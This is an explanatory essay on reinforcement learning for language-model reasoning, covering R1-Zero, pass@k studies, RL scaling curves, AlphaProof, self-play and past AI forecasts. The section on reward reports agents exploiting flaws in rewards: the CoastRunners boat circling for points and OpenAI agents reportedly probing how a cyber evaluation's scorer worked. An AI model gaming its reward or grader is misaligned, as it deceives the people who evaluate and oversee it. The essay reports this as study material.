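DeepSeek published much more in January 2025. It trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. DeepSeek prompted the model only to reason and then give an answer, and rewarded it for correct results and the right format.

| Test, one attempt per question | GPT-4o | o1 | R1-Zero |
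|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 77.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 50.6% | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| Codeforces programming contests, rating | 808 | 1,673 | 1,444 |

OpenAI compared two different products, so its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL. DeepSeek's evidence is cleaner because it tested the same model throughout training. R1-Zero began at 15.6% on AIME and ended at 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. The starting accuracy matters too, because on a problem that the model solves 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 93% chance of including at least one success. OpenAI's early web agents, which clicked at random, were far less likely to earn a reward.

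R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Guo and colleagues counted words that suggest the model is checking itself, such as "mistake", "however" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. Some of the increase may reflect longer answers. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Still, nobody had told the model to check its work, and doing so evidently increased its reward.

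R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought and was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For the released version, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable solutions, then alternated RL with more fine-tuning, including about 200,000 examples unrelated to reasoning. It used reward models for general helpfulness only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final RL stage. With longer training against these reward models, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests, much as Gao and colleagues had found with RLHF.

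### The dispute over what RL adds

R1-Zero might have learned new ways to reason, or it might have learned to use the base model's existing abilities more often. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Suppose RL raises a base model's success rate on problem X from 30% to 95% but lowers its success rate on problem Y from 2% to zero. Average accuracy on one attempt, or pass@1, rises from 16% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, so its pass@256 is more than 99%. The trained model still solves only X, so its pass@256 is 50%.

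*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. It compared Qwen and Llama models before and after RLVR, using models with 7 to 32 billion weights for the mathematics tests. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model sample its good solutions more efficiently without giving it new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did widen the range of problems the model could solve.

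Lucky guesses can raise pass@k, though. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. On a question with four options, as in GPQA, 16 guesses would do so 99% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had solved 25 questions that it usually got wrong, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. The trained model had also solved 25 such questions, with at least one sound solution for 23. Luck doesn't explain the result there, but the check covered few questions. Programming problems provide better evidence, since guessed code rarely passes a full set of tests.

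A high pass@k is also of limited use to someone who can't tell which answer is right. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, so it was able to generate better solutions than the ones it submitted under the limit.

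Other researchers report that RL does expand what a model can solve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) summarises ProRL, a study that trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. ProRL's researchers found solution strategies beyond those of the base model and attributed them to the length of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies RL. Because the guidance brings in outside knowledge, much as distillation does, the result doesn't show that rewards alone would have been enough.

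Problem difficulty seems to explain part of the disagreement. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied how many solutions a model writes for each problem during training. More solutions mainly made success more consistent on problems that the base model already solved 30% to 60% of the time. On problems it solved at most one time in 16, the extra solutions let training find rare successes, and the trained model then solved a wider range of problems.

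The most useful study so far, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and sampled 1,024 answers to every test question before and after training. BoxNet is a task from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked reasoning problems.

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1,024 before | Pass@1,024 after |
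|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the opposite results for 2024 and 2025 each reflect a difference of two problems, which could be luck. The BoxNet result is more convincing because the base model seldom solved it and the gain was large, and it grew to 67% when the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to the training set.

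The researchers also had a language model sort solutions to 240 questions by their main strategy, with 16 solutions per question from each model. After RL, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that the base model hadn't used on that question. In one programming task, all 16 base solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a binary search. That strategy may not have been new, because a base model that used binary search 5% of the time would still have a 44% chance of not using it in any of 16 solutions.

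Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain both sets of findings with a mathematical model in which RL only changes how often a language model chooses each strategy from a fixed list. The language model solves more problems within 1,024 attempts when RL favours a rare but correct strategy, and fewer when RL suppresses one. This shows that coverage can widen without new strategies, but not that RL never creates any, because the mathematical model assumes that the list is fixed.

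This evidence suggests that RLVR mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The practical gain is still large for a user who gets only one answer, because a method that worked once in a hundred attempts can become the model's usual one. However, the evidence comes mainly from small models and short training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained for 200 steps before these tests, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that much longer training, or tasks with many rounds of interaction, might produce abilities that the base model lacks.

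### The starting model and transfer to other work

DeepSeek gives pretraining much of the credit for R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues say that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of step-by-step reasoning. Some web pages in it also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose. They say this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, and RL could then strengthen the good ones.

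The same RL training can also have quite different effects on different models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems as Qwen and tested both on other subjects:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 14.3% | 33.1% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.4% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
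| ACPBench, planning | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| ToolUse, calling software tools | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

Training on mathematics made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effects on Gemma. Part of the difference probably comes from their earlier training. The Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions, whereas Qwen was a base model, so it had more to gain from learning how to answer at all.

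Some of the transfer is useful. Qwen's programming improved although its RL included no programming, while DeepMind's Atari agents transferred less well from one game to another. But success at mathematics did not reliably predict results elsewhere. Adding programming problems raised Qwen's score on CodeContests from 23.6% to 30.2% but did not restore its ability to use tools. In OpenAI's tests, people strongly preferred an early version of o1's answers to GPT-4o's for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks that depend mainly on language.

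Imitation had larger effects than RL, both good and bad. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen on 40,000 mathematics solutions from a larger model, it reached 63.0% on AIME 2024, nearly twice its score after RL. But its programming score fell to 18.8% and its instruction-following score to 22.0%. It scored zero on two other tests, which suggests it had stopped answering in the required format. RL changed the model less because the model learned from its own solutions.

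### Forecasting the returns to RL

For pretraining, a laboratory could use small runs to predict the loss of a large one. Khatri and colleagues, many of them then at Meta, set out to do the same for RLVR, in a study that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the average share of correct answers after training compute C, on problems held back from training.
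- R₀ is that share before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the share that unlimited compute would approach.
- C_mid is the compute that produces half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

If R₀ is 0.25, A is 0.61, B is 2 and C_mid is 2,000 processor-hours, the model gets 43% of answers right after 2,000 hours, 54% after 4,000, 59% after 8,000 and 60% after 16,000. Kaplan's law for pretraining has no such plateau over the range he tested, but a share of correct answers can't exceed 100%, so any curve for it must level off.

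Khatri and colleagues combined existing techniques into a method called ScaleRL and used it to train a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest. Other RL methods had different performance ceilings, and some that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones. The software that writes solutions and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities. Reducing this mismatch by using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, passed the small model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute.

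A good forecast also depends on how a laboratory divides its compute. The *IsoCompute Playbook* calculates the number of solutions generated in training by multiplying the problems per batch, the solutions per problem and the number of updates. For R1-Zero, this is 32 × 16 × 10,400, or about 5.3 million. The best number of solutions per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. In the main experiments, raising it from 512 to as many as 2,048 brought no improvement. The point where it levelled off depended on the base model and the problems, so a laboratory can't assume another's settings will work.

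Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared ScaleRL's curve with a simpler one:

R(C) = R₀ + b·ln(C/C_ref)

Here b is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. Each doubling of compute raises the score by the same amount, b × ln 2. For Qwen's mathematics training, b on AIME 2024 was 0.0566, or about 3.9 percentage points per doubling. The researchers note that Meta reported gains of this form in training scores for its Muse Spark model in April 2026.

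A straight line and a curve with a ceiling fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well, so the researchers trained to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, to see which predicted better. The straight line did when the training used mathematics alone. When programming was added, progress flattened and the curve with a ceiling was more accurate. Forecasts were good for mathematics tests and less reliable for programming and planning. The October 2026 study was a harder test of forecasting than the one by Khatri and colleagues, which mainly used problems from the same collection as the training problems.

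Short training runs can leave the performance ceiling almost unknown. On LiveCodeBench, the best fit for Qwen's mathematics training put the ceiling at 100% and the halfway point at more than a million processor-hours, which means only that the scores had not begun to level off. A model can also exceed a fitted ceiling through other training methods. The fitted ceiling for AIME 2024 was 36%, but the same Qwen model reached 63% by imitating a larger one.

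### RL's share of training compute

RL for R1-Zero ran on 512 processors for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 processor-hours. Khatri and colleagues estimated that this was 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. DeepSeek estimated that renting processors for the RL of both R1-Zero and R1, and for preparing fine-tuning data, would cost $294,000. That figure excludes the cost of pretraining the model that both were built on.

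RL compute has probably risen a great deal since, relative to pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues cite OpenAI for a more than tenfold increase in RL compute between o1 and its successor o3, and xAI for a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. The companies did not disclose the underlying amounts, so RL's share can't be calculated from these figures. If o1 had used the same proportion as R1-Zero, and o3 had the same amount of pretraining as o1, a tenfold increase would have taken RL to about 38% of pretraining compute.

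## Does reasoning training revive the game-playing programme?

A reasoning model learns through the same loop of action and reward that DeepMind used to train agents to play Pong. The other parts of the game-playing programme have been revived to very different degrees.

| Part | Game agents, 2013 to 2019 | Reasoning models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights, or imitation of people playing the same game | A pretrained language model |
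| Reward | Score or victory, sometimes with hand-written extras | A correct answer, a passed test or a verified proof |
| Search | Central to AlphaGo and AlphaZero | Mostly absent from training, but central to AlphaProof |
| Self-play | The main source of experience in Go and Dota 2 | Experimental |
| Source of tasks | One game, or a collection of existing games | Large sets of problems, plus bought or generated environments |
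| Transfer | Weak, even between levels of one game | Useful but uneven |

### Starting point and reward

The starting point has changed most. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that RL brought no meaningful improvement on AIME when first tried on language models with 7 and 16 billion weights. These models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. RL brought meaningful gains only in models with 32 billion weights or more. Size isn't the whole explanation, though. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 RL updates, while the version tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9%. DeepSeek chose the Qwen model because it came out before o1, so it could not have learned from o1's reasoning.

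The reward has changed less, and the old problem of agents exploiting flaws in it has returned. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it outscored human players. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation seemed to be drawn mainly to working out how its scorer functioned. Because a language model's training text includes material about tests and graders, it can search for a loophole deliberately instead of finding one by chance, as an agent that starts from random weights must.

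### Tree search

AlphaGo and AlphaZero chose moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. A value network estimates how good each position is, so the search does not have to play every line to the end. Training the network on the search results then improves the next search.

DeepSeek tried to copy AlphaGo's method for language. Its researchers had the model divide each answer into marked steps, used a value model to guide a search over those steps, and trained both models on the resulting answers. They give two reasons why this did not scale. First, a chess position offers a few dozen legal moves, but the possible continuations of a text multiply far faster. The team capped how far the search could extend each step, and the model then sometimes got stuck on a line of reasoning that was better than similar ones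 but not the best overall. Second, the value model was hard to train, and because it guided every step, its weaknesses affected the whole search. Search improved answers when the value model was already good, but the team could not reproduce AlphaGo's cycle of repeated improvement. They caution that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

DeepMind got the cycle working in formal mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every logical step. A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics. For example, to show that there is always a prime number of at least n, the agent can use a tactic that defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. It then has to show that p is at least n. This is true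 because n! is divisible by every number from 2 to n, so dividing n! + 1 by any of them leaves a remainder of 1.

The agent observes Lean's list of known facts and remaining goals, and its action is the next tactic. Each tactic gives a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. When a proof splits into separate goals, the return is based only on the longest branch. If one goal takes three more tactics and another takes five, the return is −5 rather than the sum, −8.

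AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights and learned in three stages:

1. **Pretraining.** It predicted the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, roughly as much text as GPT-3 saw.
2. **Imitation.** It learned from about 300,000 examples of a proof state and the tactic a person had used there.
3. **RL with search.** It tried to prove or disprove statements from a collection of about 80 million, and learned from the attempts that Lean verified.

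The third stage needed so many statements because mathematics has no equivalent of the opening position in chess, from which self-play can reach every other position. DeepMind had a version of Gemini translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean, often in several ways. Even a bad translation was useful for training, since the agent could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. This is one of the few cases where automation has solved the shortage of tasks, and it depended on a checker that needs no reference answer.

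At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned a silver-medal score. It needed days of computing, while contestants get nine hours. For the hardest problems, it generated variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them before returning to the original. On two sets of competition problems, this method solved a share of the problems 15 percentage points higher than 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips.

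AlphaProof probably succeeded where DeepSeek failed more because of Lean's feedback than because it had fewer possible continuations to consider. Lean rejects an invalid tactic at once and reports exactly what remains to be proved, whereas nobody can reliably tell whether a half-finished argument in ordinary language is sound. The number of continuations can't fully explain the difference because a tactic is also a string of text, although AlphaProof's search considers only the limited number of tactics its network proposes. DeepMind also used far more compute for RL. AlphaProof's main RL stage took about 80,000 chip-days, compared with roughly 4,200 for R1-Zero, although the chips differ.

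Researchers have since tried tree search again with ordinary text. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds it into RLVR by treating each block of 256 tokens as one move. Solutions are limited to 16,384 tokens, so each is at most 64 moves long. Longer blocks left the tree with fewer branches and made the search less likely to find a correct solution. But the training lasted only 100 steps, too few to show whether search would keep improving a model for as long as it did in Go.

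### Self-play with a language model

Sutskever valued self-play because it gives an agent opponents of the right difficulty. *Absolute Zero* (2025) gets a similar effect by having one language model both set and solve programming problems. A round goes like this:

1. The model sees a few earlier problems and writes a new program with an input. Suppose the program returns the second-largest number in a list, and the input is 3, 9, 4.
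2. The computer runs the program and records the output, which is 4. It discards programs that contain errors, could do harm or give different results when run again.
3. The model has to supply a missing part. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces 4, or write the program from several inputs and outputs.
4. The model earns a reward for each correct solution. It also earns 1 − s for setting the problem, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, but nothing if all or none of them do.

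If two of eight attempts succeed, setting the problem earns 0.75, so the rule favours harder problems than an evenly matched opponent would provide. The paper reports that the trained models outperformed others trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. The "zero" in the title refers only to those problems, since the loop starts from a model pretrained on a great deal of code.

*SPIRAL* (2025) comes closer to the old programme because its models play games against themselves, including noughts and crosses and a three-card game called Kuhn poker. It reports that this practice improved the models' results on mathematics and other reasoning tests that involved no games.

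Kuhn poker shows how that could happen. Suppose a player holds the queen and the opponent bets. The opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack a third of the time. One bet in four is then a bluff. Calling costs one chip and wins three if the bet is a bluff, so the average gain is

¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0

and the player should be indifferent. A language model can write out this calculation in the same form it would use for a probability question in an exam, so a reward for good poker can strengthen a habit that is useful elsewhere. A Go network has no comparable way to express what it knows. However, Kuhn poker is so small that a good player soon has nothing left to learn, which makes it a poor test of Sutskever's claim that self-play improves agents without limit.

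### Why transfer is uneven

The mathematical model that Cheng, Huang and colleagues used to explain the pass@k results also suggests why the same training helped Qwen and Gemma with different subjects. With a very weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, RL leaves only the strategies that the training problems supported most, in their original proportions. On a new problem, the chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes

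P(favoured and works) / P(favoured)

where both probabilities come from the model before RL. Suppose a model would attack a new problem with strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20%, and training has favoured A and B. If only A works, the success rate rises from 50% to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If only C works, it falls from 20% to zero.

Fine-tuning on worked solutions can discard more strategies than RL does, because it keeps only those the solutions happened to use, whereas RL keeps every strategy with equal support. The theory makes strong simplifying assumptions, but it explains how training can help with one subject and damage another. It may also explain why language models transfer more than game agents did, since proof by cases is useful in both mathematics and programming, but few tasks outside the game involve steering a paddle.

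### The case for an era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect that agents will generate far more data by acting than the human data used so far. They accept that game-playing agents mastered closed problems with exact rewards but could not progress to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined goals. Human text provided examples of a huge variety of tasks, so researchers largely abandoned learning from experience. Silver and Sutton think they gave up too much, because AlphaZero had discovered strategies for itself that changed how people play chess and Go.

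Silver and Sutton's best argument is that judging ideas by their results can reveal good ones that experts would overlook. An expert who only reads a cake recipe can reward only ideas that already look good to an expert, while someone who eats the cake can report that an odd recipe worked. They make a similar point about reasoning. A system trained to think like people of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would use Newton's laws. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world.

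Silver and Sutton propose rewards built from measurements. If a user wants to get fitter, a network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjust the mixture when the user is dissatisfied. The CoastRunners boat shows how such measures can go wrong, and Silver and Sutton concede that correction by users is not guaranteed to work. Some measurements also take a long time to obtain. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started from around a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. Lean can check a proof quickly, but a drug trial takes years. Silver and Sutton say this delay might slow dangerous self-improvement, but it would slow ordinary learning just as much.

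Others hold that RL only refines what pretraining supplies. Their best evidence comes from the pass@k studies, in which many trained models solved no more problems than their base models when both had enough attempts. The best evidence against this view comes from AlphaProof. After RL, it solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search, and Hubert and colleagues found that earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. The two findings are compatible because the pass@k studies mostly used short training runs. RL may add little at first and considerably more over a long run with a reliable checker.

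Silver and Sutton also wrote that training centred on human data and judgement can't take agents beyond existing human knowledge. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its language models, has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. If so, starting from human text doesn't confine a model to what humans already know. The claim is weaker evidence about training on text alone, because leading language models now get extensive RL as well.

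The joint paper treats agents built on language models as the beginning of the new era, but Sutton himself told Patel five months later that such models are the wrong foundation. Besides objecting that they lack a real goal, he said that researchers who begin with human knowledge tend to get locked into it. AlphaZero is evidence for this view, since it became stronger than AlphaGo without learning from human games, but AlphaProof and AlphaStar are evidence against it, because both depended on human examples to get started.

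The difference may be whether a beginner earns any reward. Every game of Go produces a winner, even when both players move at random, so a beginner always has a result to learn from, but random tactics almost never prove a theorem. Human data are most valuable where a beginner would otherwise earn no reward, as in most office work. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, may test his side of the argument in practice. *Learning from experience* (2026) cites reports that the company raised about $1 billion in its first funding round.

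### Games as tests and training grounds again

Games themselves have also returned, as a test of general language models. Kaggle Game Arena, which Google opened in August 2025, has these models play each other, starting with chess. Specialised chess programs are far stronger, but the aim is to compare how well general models plan against an opponent.

DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, is an agent built on Gemini and trained in games. It sees the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse, as Universe's agents did. After learning from recordings of people playing, it practised on tasks that Gemini set and scored, and DeepMind also tried it in worlds generated by Genie 3. This removes much of the manual work that held Universe back. The quality of the training now depends on how accurately Gemini judges whether the agent succeeded, and every learned reward has a similar weakness.

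The most direct test of the old ambition is ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. ARC Prize describes it as a set of new environments resembling video games. A player gets no instructions and must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the environments, but The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch that every leading model scored below 1%.

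| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's service. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored using the standard harness.

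Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted harness and its reasoning setting at zero, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The standard score is the better basis for comparing models from different companies. The adapted score may be fairer for comparing Astra with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move.

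ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. This is close to what OpenAI wanted from Universe in 2016, an agent that could use what it already knew to master an unfamiliar game quickly. It is unclear from the scores how much of that knowledge came from text, because ARC Prize has published 25 of the environments and developers can train models on those or on similar games. Astra's weights also stay fixed while it plays, so it loses what it works out about a game unless the harness saves it. Silver and Sutton want agents that keep learning across tasks for years.

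## What the forecasts of 2016 to 2019 got wrong

By 2026 general language models were learning unfamiliar games, whereas Sutskever had expected progress to go from games to general intelligence. In an email to Musk and Brockman on 12 July 2017, which OpenAI later published, he made four predictions for the next three years. He also predicted that in as little as four years a single overnight experiment would use so much computing power that, given the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He expected researchers to find that algorithm within another two to four years of experiments in a competitive multi-agent simulation, between 2023 and 2025.

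| Prediction | Outcome | Date reached | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" by July 2020 | Not solved. OpenAI ended its robotics research about three months after the deadline | – | – |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem by July 2020 | An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 | May 2026 | Reasoning model |
| AI wins programming contests consistently by July 2020 | OpenAI reported solving all 12 problems at the world finals for university teams | September 2025 | Reasoning models |
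| Convincing chatbots by July 2020, though none that pass the Turing test | ChatGPT | November 2022 | Pretraining and RLHF |
| The algorithm for AGI, from a multi-agent simulation, by 2023 to 2025 | Hassabis still thought in January 2026 that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs | – | – |

The date in the third row is generous, because one perfect contest isn't the same as winning consistently. The theorem prediction is even harder to score, because Sutskever didn't say what would count. On a loose reading, it had already come true in 1996, when a computer program called EQP proved that every Robbins algebra is Boolean, a question open since the 1930s. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) treats that proof as brute-force search in which the computer proposed no new idea.

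The Erdős result fits the prediction better. Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than n. The OpenAI model used ideas from algebraic number theory to find arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument, and according to Liu, many mathematicians think it is good enough for a top journal.

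Later claims are bigger but less settled. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down. Liu points out that the proof covers only fluids acted on by an outside force. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians call the 166-page proof technically correct but say they have learned very little from it.

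### Timing

Sutskever was also too optimistic over shorter periods. In June 2017 he expected to solve one-against-one Dota in a month. It took two, and OpenAI's bot beat the world's best players on 11 August. He promised that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's Cube, spin a pen or roll a pair of Chinese balls. The cube took 28 months. In July he wrote that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier, by the end of August, but researchers still haven't solved them. The goals that AI reached took roughly two to five times as long as he expected. He was asking Musk for money to expand OpenAI from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, so he had a reason to promise quick results.

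He also expected hardware for deep learning to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. *AI and compute*, which Dario Amodei, Danny Hernandez and four other OpenAI researchers (including Sutskever) published in May 2018, made a similar argument from data. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, or grown about elevenfold a year, and gave reasons why this might continue. DeepMind's Gopher, which appeared 19 months after GPT-3, used about 1.6 times as much compute. On the 2018 trend it would have used more than 40 times as much. Gopher may not have been the largest run of its day, but that would not explain so wide a gap. The OpenAI researchers were right that laboratories would keep buying more compute, but they overestimated how fast it would grow. They also could not tell from the trend whether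 compute was better used on games or text.

### The order of abilities

In May and June 2016, 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific things, among other questions. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report the median answers, six of which appear here:

| Milestone | Median forecast, in years from 2016 | Outcome |
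|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 5.6 | Not reached by February 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 6 | Not reached by February 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 8.2 | 2021 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 9.6 | 2023, though judges disagree |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 | 2025, without the exam's time limit |
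| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which theorems to prove | 43.4 | Partly, in 2026 |

The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry 28 years before a machine matched the best students at the Putnam, an American undergraduate mathematics contest. Robots had not met the laundry goal by the predicted date, but a machine met the Putnam goal about 24 years early. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best student got 90. For each problem, the system started with 64 attempted proofs and checked each one 64 times. No student could do those 4,096 checks per problem in the six hours allowed.

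Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's prover solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam exam in Lean, eight of them within the time allowed. At ten points a problem, those eight would earn 80 points. The top student scored 110, according to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes an agent that solved all 12 without a purpose-built prover, using Claude, a general language model, connected to software for checking proofs.

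The last milestone in the table is only partly met because people still choose most of the problems and because the output is uneven. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, about half of them unverified. Within days it withdrew three and revised fourteen.

Levermore (2023) reviewed all 32 milestones in February 2023 and concluded that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The finding on games may understate what was feasible. The survey asked when a well-funded laboratory could do a task within a year if it chose to, but Levermore could count only what laboratories had publicly done, and the leading ones put much less effort into games after 2019. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players in 2019, three years before the forecast date for beating the best, and DeepMind might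 have closed the remaining gap if it had kept trying.

The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2061 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Sutskever's latest date for the AGI algorithm was 2025. That was too early, but it would still be closer than 2061 if such machines arrive before 2043.

### Route and transfer

Sutskever's larger mistake was to expect generality to come from a simulation full of competing agents. Evidence against this appeared within months, in a laser-tag experiment that Marc Lanctot and colleagues presented in December 2017. Pairs of agents learned to hunt and shoot each other, but each agent had learned to beat one particular opponent. When the researchers matched agents from different training runs, both played badly, even though the runs differed only in their random seed.

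The best-known sceptical account of the period is *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, a February 2018 essay by Alex Irpan, then at Google Brain. Irpan wrote that when people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that he thought this answer was right at least 70% of the time. He looked for practical uses and found only two, both at Google. One saved power in data centres and the other helped to design image classifiers.

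Irpan also listed nine ways RL might come to work. One was to use it "just as the fine-tuning step", starting from a reasonable prior instead of a random policy. Another was to learn the reward from human ratings. OpenAI's InstructGPT combined the two four years later. Irpan deserves only some credit for anticipating it, because he didn't say which of the nine was most likely. He also thought a prior for real-world tasks would be very hard to design. He hoped to get one by training agents on many related tasks, but pretraining on text provided it instead, without anyone having to design it.

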